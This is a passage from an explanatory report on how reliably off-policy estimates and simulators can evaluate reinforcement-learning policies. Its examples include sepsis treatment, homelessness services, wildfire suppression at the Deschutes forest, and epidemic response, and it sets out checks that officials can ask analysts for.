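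These tests guaranteed overlap, which made estimation easier. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) dropped that guarantee for half of their benchmark. Their tasks were simulated robots that walk, swim, cross mazes or open doors with a mechanical hand. They supplied between 10 and 96 policies for each task and ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its value. They measured how far the estimates were from the truth, how well they ranked the policies, and how much an agency would lose by adopting the policy with the highest estimate.

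None of the six approaches tested came close to perfect on any measure. When the records covered the task well and the policies had been trained on them, the correlation between estimated and true rankings was 0.69. It fell to 0.25 when the records came from narrower sources, such as human demonstrations, and the policies had been trained on other data. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 means putting about 75% of pairs of policies in the right order, and 0.25 means about 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

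When the records had good coverage, learned models and fitted Q evaluation beat weighting on every measure. On the harder records, fitted Q evaluation still had the smallest errors, but weighting and the doubly robust method ranked the policies better. On some tasks a learned model gave nearly every policy the same value, while on others fitted Q evaluation greatly overestimated poor policies. Overestimation is more dangerous for an agency because it can lead officials to adopt a bad policy.

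Both benchmarks are now several years old, and newer work still depends largely on artificial data. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains that this is because ordinary records do not contain the outcomes of actions nobody took. The paper tests its method on synthetic problems, real news articles with invented outcomes, and film ratings with simulated user responses.

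The newer tests cover different questions, including how to choose among estimators. Voloshin and colleagues had noted the lack of a systematic way to do this, and *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) sets out a way to test such choices. An analyst generates records from a known model, gives a selection method several rival models, and checks whether the model it picks gives the right value for each target policy.

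*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests seven estimators in a setting closer to public services, a simplified programme for deciding when to make extra visits to families in need. It compares their estimates with exact values over 500 repetitions, with horizons from 4 to 64 decisions. Overlap is good, since no single decision has a weight above 1.8, but the weights for 16 decisions can still multiply to about 12,000.

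Mandyam and colleagues used real records of potassium treatment to check estimates against known results. They divided hospital patients into two groups whose doctors had followed different dosing habits, used one group's records to estimate the results of the other group's dosing, and compared the estimate with what had happened. An agency could do the same with two districts that handle similar fires differently. The test can show that an estimator fails, but passing it is weaker evidence that the estimator is accurate for a policy no district has ever followed.

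### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on hospital records to look for a better treatment policy.

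Researchers started with 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. For every four hours of a patient's stay, they assigned the patient's condition to one of 750 states and the treatment to one of 25 combinations of doses. They scored survival as plus 100 points and death as minus 100. They built 500 candidate policies from four-fifths of the Boston patients and used the rest to choose the policy with the best lower bound on its estimated value. They then evaluated that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Using self-normalised weighting, they estimated its median value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors.

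Without discounting, a score of 84.5 corresponds to about 8% of patients dying, and the doctors' score corresponds to about 22%. This conversion seems to overstate deaths, since only 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Even so, the estimate implied that different doses of two familiar treatments would at least halve mortality. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality.

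#### How few patients supported the estimate

Three members of that team had also worked on a paper about the weaknesses of such estimates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar policy on sepsis patients from the same Boston database, also with 750 states. They held back 3,855 patients to evaluate it. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment at every step of their stay. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, the number was only 167.

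Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes. The formula given earlier would produce even lower figures, because it also reduces the count when weights are uneven. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 for patients in general, so the estimate depended on people who left or died early.

This can distort a comparison. Suppose 90 of 100 patients are mildly ill, get no drugs, and have a 5% death rate. The other ten are severely ill, all get drugs, and half of them die. The overall death rate is 9.5%. If an analyst evaluates a policy of never giving drugs, only the 90 mild cases match it, so self-normalised weighting gives an estimated death rate of 5%. Withholding drugs seems to prevent nearly half the deaths, although no severely ill patient went without them. Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen in the real records,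 where a policy of never treating anyone scored higher than every other policy they compared on one of the weighted estimates.

Training can produce the same mistake. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm learned to associate aggressive treatment with death. It had almost no examples of how such patients fared without treatment, so a policy could look good by recommending what doctors had rarely done.

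Gottesman and colleagues also tested two other grounds for confidence in learned policies. Some earlier researchers had defended their policies by showing that patients were most likely to survive when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and Komorowski and colleagues later did the same for the AI Clinician. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for policies of random doses and no treatment, because doctors give small doses to patients who are less ill. When they grouped patients' conditions into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatments.

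#### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same warning sign in the published policy's own results, where giving no drugs scored better than the doctors did in most of the 500 runs. They also argued that the evaluation barely tested the policy on hard cases. If a very sick patient died despite correct treatment, the death counted against the doctors, but it barely affected the policy's score if the policy would have chosen a different treatment.

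They also tried to reproduce the work with 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one patient's record, their version of the policy recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target.

The original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much narrower group of patients, and that one patient's chart proves little. They also explained that the no-drug policy scored well because weighting kept only the healthiest patients, and argued that the AI Clinician did not share this flaw because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This difference between the two policies does not show that the patients who matched the AI Clinician were typical.

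Komorowski and colleagues replied to the concern about rare treatments that they had excluded rarely seen options. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment, but in the other 237, 5% or fewer had. The evaluation also depends more on whole stays than on single decisions. Even if doctors followed the recommendation half the time at every step, only one 13-step stay in 8,192 would match it throughout.

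Their reply also reported that the model behind the policy predicted a death rate of 22.47%, when the actual rate was 22.5%. But this check did not test the new policy, because the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatments, for which data were plentiful.

Neither the critics nor the creators of the AI Clinician showed whether it would help or harm patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in the reply that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed testing on live cases. The evidence was too weak to support the 2018 claim that its treatments were "on average reliably higher" in value than doctors'. Results from the second set of hospitals did not resolve this, because the team used the same weighting method there.

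### Later hospital studies

The shortage of matching patients persists. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an effective sample size of 1.9 from 500 patients, even after capping 47% of the single-decision weights. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. They point out that the effective sample size does not measure how much data fitted Q evaluation uses, because that method can learn from patients who match the policy for only part of their stay.

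Fitted Q evaluation can mislead too. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug choices after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients from 20 Korean hospitals. Weighting left an effective sample of about 94 patients (0.21%), so Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation. This method estimated that the learned policy outperformed doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), on a scale where the smallest difference that matters to patients is 0.167. After Rhee adjusted the reward by subtracting the outcome a model predicted from each patient's condition on admission, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which was indistinguishable from zero.

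Rhee concludes that the original reward mostly reflected how ill patients were at the start. In principle, though, the subtraction should not change the gap between two policies, because both start with the same patients. The drop suggests that fitted Q evaluation had not fully separated severity from treatment, even though the records included severity. Part of the drop may have occurred because the adjusted reward also left out separate terms for death and for a very good recovery. The study covers only one registry, but the same risk applies to any agency whose staff give the most help to the worst cases.

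Fire agencies do this when they send more crews to more dangerous fires. Hospitals also have advantages that most agencies lack. They treat thousands of similar patients, measure them every few hours and learn within months who survived. Even with these records, an estimate can depend on just two patients, so an agency with fewer and longer trajectories should not expect more reliable estimates.

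### Matching homeless people to housing support

Estimates from past records are more promising for allocation decisions, which involve many people and often only one main choice for each. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data with an Application to Homeless Services Delivery* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2022) uses records from the US Homeless Management Information System to design rules for allocating scarce housing and support.

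The researchers' rules assign each person to a queue based on their characteristics. The rules specify which kinds of help each queue can receive, and people within a queue are served in order of arrival. The researchers used causal inference methods to estimate from past placements how likely each kind of help was to end homelessness for different people. An optimiser then chose the eligibility rules with the best expected results, subject to limits on waiting times and on differences between groups. The researchers estimated that waiting times would be as short as under a first-come, first-served rule. The estimated rate of leaving homelessness rose by 7% for Black people and 15% for those under 17.

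These figures estimate what would have happened, and they depend on assumptions that the records cannot confirm. The main one is no hidden confounding, meaning that the records include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A caseworker who offers housing to someone who seems ready to keep a tenancy may never record that impression, and housing will then look more effective than it is. The overlap assumption, that people with similar records had some chance of receiving each option, is easier to check. It would have failed if staff had followed a strict cut-off on a vulnerability score, because the records would contain no one just below the cut-off who received the more intensive help.

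The fairness constraint depends on the same estimates, because the optimiser can only equalise predicted outcomes. These predictions are least certain for small groups with few past placements, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still leave one of those groups worse off.

### Could wildfire or epidemic records support an estimate?

Past records could probably support reliable estimates for some routine wildfire decisions. The United States has tens of thousands of fires a year, and dispatchers facing similar fires will sometimes have sent different numbers of crews. A policy that changed the first dispatch slightly would have a short horizon and many comparable records. Analysts would still need to know what the dispatcher knew at the time, including which crews were free, because a shortage of crews affects both the decision and the outcome.

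A policy on when to let fires burn is much harder to evaluate. Its benefits take decades to appear, and each forest provides only one trajectory in a hundred years. Managers have also tended to let fires burn where they expected little harm, for reasons that may not have been recorded. A database with one strategy per fire would also reduce the superintendent's three decisions at Dragon Bravo to one and leave out the forecasts behind them.

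Epidemic records are weaker still for this purpose. Suppose 50 regions each made a weekly decision about restrictions for a year, with an 80% chance each week of matching the target policy's choice. The chance that a given region matched for all 52 weeks is about one in 110,000. Regions also copy and infect one another, so 50 regions provide less information than 50 independent records would. People stay home voluntarily when the news is bad, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an order from the effect of the fear that prompted it. A fitted model could still produce an estimate, but it would depend mostly on the model's assumptions about how disease spreads.

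Agencies can make their future records more useful. Deshmukh and colleagues describe work in which Hanna and colleagues search for the data-collection method that will make a later estimate most precise. When a fire agency's managers consider two dispatch plans equally safe, the agency could apply this idea modestly by choosing between them at random and recording the odds.

### What to look for in an off-policy evaluation

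Official readers cannot rerun the analysis, but they can ask for five things.

1. **Overlap plots.** The report should show how often staff took the recommended action in each type of case. For a sequence of decisions it should also show how many complete trajectories match, because a policy can look familiar at every step and still match almost nobody from start to finish. It should name the cases with no match, since those are where the estimate depends entirely on a model.

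2. **The effective sample size, and who is in it.** Rhee proposes a minimum of 10% of the records, but nobody has tested that threshold outside the Korean registry. The number itself is more informative, together with the share of the weight carried by the largest record. The report should also compare the matching cases with the rest, as Gottesman and colleagues did when they found unusually short stays.

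3. **Agreement between estimators that can fail in different ways.** *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates side by side, which is good practice, but one of the four uses another's predictions, so those two are likely to agree. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treats agreement as a diagnostic, because all the estimators can share a false assumption. A useful extra test is to score a policy of doing nothing and a policy of acting at random. If either beats experienced staff, the evaluation is probably at fault.

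4. **Results from a later period.** Zhao warns that splitting records at random hides changes in practice over time. Analysts should build the policy on earlier years and evaluate it on later ones. They should also use the earlier records to predict the results of what staff actually did in the later years, because that is a prediction they can check.

5. **A method chosen before anyone saw the results.** With 33 estimators and no consistent winner, an analyst can easily find one that favours the new policy. Rhee alone tried 14 versions of the reward. A dated plan should fix the reward, the estimator, any cap on the weights and the result that would lead the agency to reject the policy. The report should disclose every departure from that plan, along with the number of candidate policies the analysts tried.

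## Simulator error and the wildfire suppression studies

Past records contain little evidence about letting fires burn, so researchers have turned to simulators, which can run a hundred years of fires repeatedly. Errors in a simulator distort its estimate of each policy's value, and a search for the best policy favours policies whose value is overestimated.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's value in a simulator can be from its value in the world. It starts from the probabilities of what happens next. If a simulator gives a fire a 3% chance of reaching the tree crowns and the true chance is 4%, the simulator is off by one percentage point. The largest such gap, over every event that could happen next, is the *total variation* distance. Suppose this distance is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action, and the rewards are correct and lie between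 0 and 1. Then, with no end to the horizon,

$$|V_\pi - \hat V_\pi| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V_\pi$ is the policy's true value and $\hat V_\pi$ is its value in the simulator.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the simulator has up to a 1% chance each year of moving to the wrong state. A forest that earned the full reward of 1 every year would have a value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so values range from 0 to 20. At worst, a wrong move changes all later rewards, which are worth up to 19 in total after a year's discounting. One year's error can therefore shift the value by up to 1% of 19, or 0.19. Adding up the discounted errors from every year multiplies this by 20, for a total of up to 3.8.

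Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates the worst case. The sum charges for a new 1% error every year, even in trajectories where the simulator and the world have already parted. After $t$ years, at least $0.99^t$ of the probability still agrees. Counting errors that way gives

$$|V_\pi - \hat V_\pi| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

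or about 3.2 in this example. They prove that no smaller limit is possible with a case much like this one. In the simulator, a forest earns 1 every year for ever. The real forest has a 1% chance each year of burning so badly that it never earns anything again. The simulator puts the value at 20, and the true value is 16.8. A year-by-year test would make this simulator look excellent, because its forecast would be right 99 years in 100. Over a hundred years without discounting, it would predict a total of 100 when the true average is about 63.

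The simulator might overestimate the value of the policy it ranks first by 3.2 and underestimate the value of the best policy by 3.2. As Lobel and Parr show, an agency that adopted the top-ranked policy could then lose up to twice the limit, or 6.4 out of 20, compared with adopting the best one.

An agency cannot calculate this limit for a real forest because nobody can measure the largest error over every state and action on a map of a million pixels. Real errors also partly cancel out, so the actual gap may be much smaller than the limit. The lemma still shows that accurate short-term forecasts don't prove a simulator can reliably estimate a policy's value over decades. The same arithmetic applies to simulated epidemics.

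### Why the winning policy looks too good

Even with a perfect simulator, the policy that wins a search can have a misleading score. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and each one's score is the average of a limited number of random runs. Some scores will be too high by luck, and the search picks the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of those errors, on average. The figure is about 1.5 for 10 policies and about 3.2 for 1,000. The overestimate is smaller when the policies truly differ, because merit also affects which one wins.

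In the Oregon search, each score was the average reward of 30 simulated trajectories. If the rewards of single trajectories had a standard deviation of 10 units, these averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.8. The highest-scoring of 100 equally good policies would then look about 4.6 units better than it is.

Analysts can remove this bias by rerunning the winning policy with new random events and reporting only the new score. Errors in the simulator would remain, because they recur in every run.

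### How a search finds a simulator's mistakes

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) studies this problem in simulators learned from data. These simulators are usually trained to minimise average error over the recorded situations, but the estimate of a policy's value depends on accuracy in the situations the policy leads to. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one step that a policy can repeat indefinitely. If that error produces high simulated rewards, a search for the highest-scoring policy will tend to find one that repeats the step.

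In one of their examples, an agent crosses a room through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushes it downwards. Data from random movements include few visits to the gap, so the first simulator predicts the wind there badly, even though any policy that crosses the room has to pass through the gap.

Their remedy is to look for such places deliberately. A second network, the critic, learns where simulated steps differ from real ones. A data-gathering policy is then rewarded for reaching the places where the simulator is most wrong, and the simulator is retrained on the data that policy collects. In five simulated control tasks, this reduced the error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. In the pendulum-balancing task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. An official who compared only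 the average errors would have picked the simulator that was less accurate in the sensitive situations.

Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators, then tested them in the environment the simulators imitated. Policies from simulators trained the usual way failed in three of four tasks, while policies from simulators trained with the researchers' method came close to the best possible result in all four. The "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, so the experiment tested transfer from one program to another.

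A fire agency could not copy the method directly. It sends a policy into the conditions that the simulator predicts least accurately, for a million steps in these tests. In a forest, that would mean letting fires burn in weather and fuel that nobody understands well. Analysts can still apply the idea without real fires, by listing the simulated situations that give a winning policy most of its advantage and asking fire scientists whether those parts of the simulator are credible.

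### The Deschutes simulator

The most detailed attempt to find a suppression policy by simulation covers the part of the Deschutes National Forest described at the start. Its simulator, from Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues' *Allowing a wildfire to burn* (2013), combines several existing models and runs them in a yearly cycle.

The cycle starts with lightning and other ignitions, which the program draws from patterns in local records for 1985 to 2009. It also draws a whole season of weather from those 25 years. A fire-spread model called FARSITE calculates where each fire goes. If crews fight the fire, a statistical model gives their chance of containing it each day. If crews do not fight it, the fire burns until the weather turns mild and damp or the season ends on 31 October. A table built from a forest growth model then updates the trees and fuel on every 30-metre pixel.

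Several of these choices matter for a hundred-year policy. Since the weather comes from 25 past seasons, no simulated season is worse than the worst of those, and the climate does not warm. The program treats a burned pixel as unable to burn again for a fixed time, from 20 years for dry ponderosa pine to 50 years for lodgepole pine. Houtman and colleagues took these times from published fire intervals and expert opinion. If brush and grass can carry a new fire sooner, the simulator overstates the protection that an earlier fire provides, and a policy search will tend to favour letting fires burn.

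In 2013, Houtman and colleagues estimated how much letting one fire burn would save on fighting later ones. They simulated 500 starting fires, each with 50 possible futures. They ran every future twice with the same later ignitions and weather, once with the first fire suppressed and once with it left to burn. They assumed that crews would fight every later fire.

Letting the first fire burn reduced later suppression costs by an average of $2.47 million, with a 95% interval of $2.36 million to $2.59 million. Most of the benefit came within about 25 years, before the fuel grew back. In a few simulated futures, costs rose because the young growth after the first fire spread flames faster than the old forest would have. The interval is narrow because the researchers ran 25,000 pairs of simulations. It measures only chance differences between simulated futures, not error in the models, so it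 would be just as narrow if the regrowth times were wrong.

Houtman and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the timber lost to fire, assuming the whole area was managed for timber and nobody salvaged burned trees. The average loss was about $18 million, far more than the savings. On that basis, letting the fire burn paid off for only 23 of the 500 fires. They regarded the timber figure as an upper bound and expected that letting the fire burn would pay off more often under a more realistic estimate.

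### A fast substitute for a slow simulator

The 2013 study compared two choices for a single fire. Finding a good policy for every fire requires many more runs, and by 2017 each run could take up to seven hours. McGregor and colleagues used a search that tries ten policies in each round and simulates 30 trajectories for each policy. On the full simulator, one round could take 2,100 hours of computing, or nearly three months on one machine.

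They therefore searched with a surrogate model, described by McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) in *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo*. They first ran the full simulator once for each of 360 "seed" policies, which determined whether to suppress a fire based on fuel dryness and the date. For every step, they stored the state of the forest before the fire, the weather, the action, the reward and the state of the forest afterwards.

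The surrogate tests a new policy by stitching stored steps together. It finds the stored forest from the same year that best matches the current one on summaries such as tree height, canopy cover and the number of pixels with heavy fuel. It applies the new policy to the ignition and weather stored with that forest, then retrieves the stored reward and the stored forest that followed. That forest becomes the current one, and the process repeats until the hundred years are over. The surrogate does not reuse a stored step, so its trajectories do not keep repeating the same fire.

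Borrowing the weather is legitimate because neither the trees nor the manager's decision affects where lightning strikes or how the wind blows. The action is harder to handle because the seed policy may have suppressed a fire that the new policy would let burn. Skipping such cases would change the mix of weather, since the seed policies chose their actions partly by the weather. The researchers avoided this by simulating both actions at every stored decision.

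McGregor and colleagues tested the surrogate on three policies, comparing its results with 30 trajectories from the full simulator for each. The first policy resembled the seeds, and even randomly chosen stored trajectories gave accurate results for it. The second suppressed fires only in the northern half of the map, as managers might if houses stood there. On this policy, an older stitching method stayed inaccurate no matter how many steps it could use, while the new method's error fell quickly as the store grew. The third switched from letting fires burn to suppressing them once heavy fuel covered 30% of the land, and the surrogate did better on it without the extra simulated actions.

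The surrogate can therefore imitate some policies quite unlike its seeds. But the researchers judged it by the medians of 20 quantities, such as area burned and timber lost. A surrogate could match every median and still be inaccurate about the rare years when a fire destroys much of the forest.

### Four sets of interests, four policies

The search adjusted the policy's 14 thresholds. After each round, it fitted a statistical model that predicted a policy's score from its thresholds. It then chose five new policies that looked promising under that model, and five random ones so that the search would not settle too early on one region of threshold values.

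McGregor and colleagues ran this search for four imagined constituencies, each with its own selection from the five reward components: costs, timber, restoration, smoke and recreation.

| Constituency | What its reward reflects | Policy the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | The interests of a decision-maker who does not pay for firefighting | Let most fires burn, mainly to restore the vegetation |
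| Timber | Harvest and suppression costs | Let most fires burn, because harvests rose |
| Home owners | Smoke and recreation | Suppress about 80% of fires |
| Composite | An unweighted sum of all the components | Let most fires burn, much as for politics and timber |

The home owners' policy is a compromise, because suppressing fires reduces smoke but occasional fires clear the undergrowth and produce the open forest that visitors like. None of the five components measures houses lost to fire. This omission may matter little in the study area, which is fairly far from dense housing, but it makes the policy unsuitable for a forest beside a town. The composite also depends on the units of each component, since even an unweighted sum implies a dollar value for a smoky day. Methods for choosing such weights come later, with the evidence on objectives.

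The timber result appears to conflict with the 2013 study, in which the estimated timber losses made letting a fire burn a bad choice in 477 of 500 cases. But the studies addressed different questions, since crews in the 2013 simulations fought every fire after the first. The studies also modelled timber differently. The earlier estimate assumed that crown fires killed whole stands and that nobody sold the dead trees. The later simulator included a harvest scheduler, a program that decides which trees companies cut. McGregor and colleagues report that high harvests often followed fires because of complex interactions between the scheduler and the trees' size, age and species. The policy may reflect a real opportunity or a quirk in the scheduler. It would score highly in either case, so a timber company would need evidence from actual harvests before relying on it.

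The simulator's treatment of costs also favours letting fires burn. A fire that managers leave alone costs nothing to manage, and they cannot decide to suppress it later. The Dragon Bravo fire, which managers first chose to confine, cost $141 million to suppress. The Oregon forest has fewer buildings, but a simulator without such reversals leaves out some of the most expensive outcomes of letting a fire burn.

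### What the check established

McGregor and colleagues ran each winning policy at least 50 times on the full simulator. They did the same for two simple rules, suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn.

The surrogate overestimated all four winners, but each estimate fell within the middle half of the full simulator's results, and the researchers concluded that the surrogate was accurate.

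That is a lenient test. The middle half shows how much single hundred-year trajectories vary, but a policy's value is their average. If the results follow a bell curve, the middle half extends about 0.67 standard deviations on either side of the average. An average of 50 runs typically has an error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so an estimate could pass with an error nearly five times that large.

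The 50 runs were also too few to rank the policies for any constituency except the home owners, whose policy clearly beat all the others. For the other three constituencies, the check did not show that the optimised policy was better than letting every fire burn. Detecting a modest difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 independent runs of each policy, or up to 2,800 hours of computing. Giving every policy the same weather and ignitions, as in the 2013 study, would probably greatly reduce the number of runs needed.

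Most importantly, the researchers checked the surrogate against a simulator, not a real forest, so their results show how well one program imitates another. If the full simulator is wrong about regrowth, wind or the work of fire crews, even a perfect surrogate will reproduce the mistake. The 2013 paper reports one comparison with reality, which found that the average weather severity on simulated ignition days was within one percentage point of the historical figure. This supports the simulator's inputs but doesn't show whether the simulated fires grow or stop as real ones would.

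### Simulators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made simulators much faster. Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxWildfire*, built one that runs on graphics processors and is 6 to 35 times as fast as a recent competitor. It divides the land into cells. Each burning cell sends sparks to its neighbours at a rate that depends on wind, slope and vegetation, and an unburned cell ignites with probability

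$$p = 1 - e^{-g\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the expected number of sparks arriving in one step and $g$ measures how easily the cell catches fire. The model does not yet include humidity or temperature.

The table sets this simulator beside two wildfire studies from 2026.

| Study | Simulated task | Comparison | Result | Where the test took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çakır and colleagues | One air tanker on a 20 × 20 grid | No other policy | Reward rose during training as the agent learned to put out fires | The training simulator |
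| *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* | One helicopter on a 240 × 160 grid | A fixed rule that dropped water without observing the fire | 1,529 cells burned, against 4,931 | New maps in the training simulator |
| *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* | Eight crews, bulldozers and aircraft on a 64 × 64 grid | The same learning method with a different reward | Burn score of 20.9%, against 26.6% | 30 new fires in the training simulator |

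All three studies tested their policies in the simulator used for training. Testing on new maps and fires shows that a policy has not simply memorised its training cases, but it cannot reveal a simulator error that occurs on every map.

Çakır and colleagues wanted to demonstrate that an agent could learn in their simulator. A rising training curve is enough for that, but it does not show whether the agent beats a simple rule such as flying to the nearest flames and dropping water. The helitack study's comparison is weak because its fixed rule could not observe the fire, which also helps explain why the rule used 47 drops and the trained helicopter used 18. The study reports only one result for each policy, not a range over repeated fires, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

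The replayable benchmark is more careful. Its burn score is the average time that cells spend burning, up to a cap, so lower is better. The researcher compared two rewards, training eight copies of the policy with each and testing them all on the same fires. The score was 26.6% when every crew received the same team reward and 20.9% when each crew was rewarded for the burning that its own action prevented. The 95% interval for the improvement was 3.7 to 7.7 percentage points. This is good evidence about how to train such policies in this simulator, but not about how they would compare with human crews, and the researcher warns that the results should not guide real firefighting.

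The benchmark also shows how much a policy's score can depend on the simulator's rules. The researcher repeated the training after requiring ground crews to carry and refill their water and allowing them to start firebreaks from burned ground. With both changes, the better policy's score fell from 20.9% to 11.3%, a larger shift than the original gain from better rewards. The policy trained with the better reward still scored higher in every comparison, so the ranking of the two training methods was more reliable than either score. An agency could request the same test for any simulated policy. If the policy no longer scores higher than the alternatives when analysts change an uncertain rule, the evidence for it depends on that rule.

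A faster simulator helps with some of these problems. It allows more runs per policy, which reduces the effect of luck, and makes it practical to test policies under many different assumptions. But it also lets a computer try far more policies, which gives the search more chances to find one that scores well because of the simulator's mistakes.

### How closely simulated fires match real ones

FARSITE and the helitack simulator both use equations that Richard Rothermel published in 1972. The equations estimate how fast a fire spreads by dividing the heat that reaches the unburned fuel by the heat needed to ignite it. They then adjust this basic rate $R$ for wind and slope:

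$$R_{\text{eff}} = R\,(1 + \Phi_w + \Phi_s)$$

Suppose that on flat ground the true wind factor $\Phi_w$ is 4 and the simulator uses 3. The simulated fire then spreads at four times the basic rate instead of five, which is 20% too slow. If the fire keeps the same shape, its simulated area after a given time is 36% too small, because area grows with the square of distance. The two simulators share these equations, so doing well in both is a less independent test of a policy than it may seem.

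Researchers often compare a simulated fire with a real one by dividing the area that both burned by the area that either burned. Two 1,000-acre fires that share 800 acres score 800/1,200, or 0.67. Çakır and colleagues used this measure after adjusting their simulator to match a 2020 wildfire called Bear, and it scored slightly higher than the competing program. But they adjusted and scored both programs on the same fire. A convincing test would use some fires to adjust the simulator and others, especially fires in extreme weather, to check its predictions.

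*Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* tested one component on later real data. Its forecasting model predicts whether a fire will start at a given place and date, and the paper reports 73.1% accuracy for January to April 2025. The counts in the paper give 26.9%, apparently because the labels for right and wrong predictions were swapped. Even 73.1% accuracy at predicting fire starts would not be evidence that the simulation correctly models how a fire spreads or how the helicopter affects it.

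The effect of suppression is harder to check than the spread of a fire, and it matters more for these policies. A suppression policy's value depends on how fighting a fire changes the outcome. In the Deschutes simulator, suppression changes the outcome by changing how long the fire burns. The simulator uses a statistical model of how crews contained large fires to set the duration of a fire that crews fight, and the researchers' rule about mild weather and the end of the season to set the duration of a fire left alone. Houtman and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that knowledge was lacking about how suppression affects a fire's final size, damage and even management cost.

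Matching past fires does not fill this gap, because crews fought most of the large fires on record, and the final perimeters reflect their work as well as the weather and the fuel. If analysts fit a model that leaves out crews to such a fire, the fitted spread rate will be too low for a fire that nobody fights. The model will match the historical map but make letting fires burn look safer than it is.

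The replayable benchmark shows that a model can predict outcomes well but the effects of actions badly. Some of its policies learned with the help of a network that predicted the team's total reward. Four of these networks explained more than 90% of the variation in that total. But when the researcher replayed saved moments with each possible action and the same random events, the networks' estimates of how much each action mattered proved 9 to 42 times too large. Nobody can replay a real forest fire with and without a crew, as they can in a simulator. The nearest substitute is to test a simulator's predictions separately on fires that crews fought and fires that managers let burn. The second group is small, and under the 2026 presumption of full suppression it will grow slowly.

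## Simulation studies of epidemic response

Governments have fought nearly every large outbreak on record, as they have with wildfires, so past data provide little evidence about other responses. An epidemic simulator must also account for people changing their behaviour as the news worsens and for possible changes in the virus.

### How epidemic simulators work

A *compartmental model* divides the population into groups and tracks how many people are in each. In the simplest version, people are susceptible, infected or removed, which means that they have recovered or died. Each day,

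$$\text{new infections} = \beta\,\frac{S I}{n}, \qquad \text{removals} = \nu I$$

where $S$ and $I$ are the numbers of susceptible and infected people, $n$ is the population, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\nu$ is the share of infected people who stop being infectious each day. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so each infected person infects about $\beta/\nu$ others. Epidemiologists call this average the *reproduction number*. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\nu$ at 1/14, it is 1.4. A simulated stay-at-home order works by lowering $\beta$.

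An *agent-based model* simulates individuals who go to work, school or the shops and can catch the infection from people there. It can represent measures aimed at particular places, which a simple compartmental model can't, but it takes far more computing and needs many more assumptions about who meets whom.

Small errors grow quickly in both kinds of model. Over ten generations of spread, cases multiply 2.6-fold at a reproduction number of 1.1 and more than sixfold at 1.2, so an error of less than 10% changes the projected number of cases by a factor of 2.4. Near 1, a similar error can change whether cases are projected to rise or fall. After ten generations, they are down 40% at 0.95 and up 63% at 1.05. The reproduction number will be close to 1 much of the time under a government that avoids both a surge and an unnecessary lockdown.

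Such errors do less harm under a policy that reacts to the outbreak than under a fixed timetable, because rising cases prompt tighter restrictions. But the correction comes late, since deaths and intensive care admissions reflect infections from weeks earlier, and cases keep growing in the meantime.

### Why matching a past outbreak is weak evidence

Modellers calibrate a simulator by setting its parameters so that its output matches past data. As with fire simulators, a close match doesn't show that the simulator can predict the effect of a different intervention.

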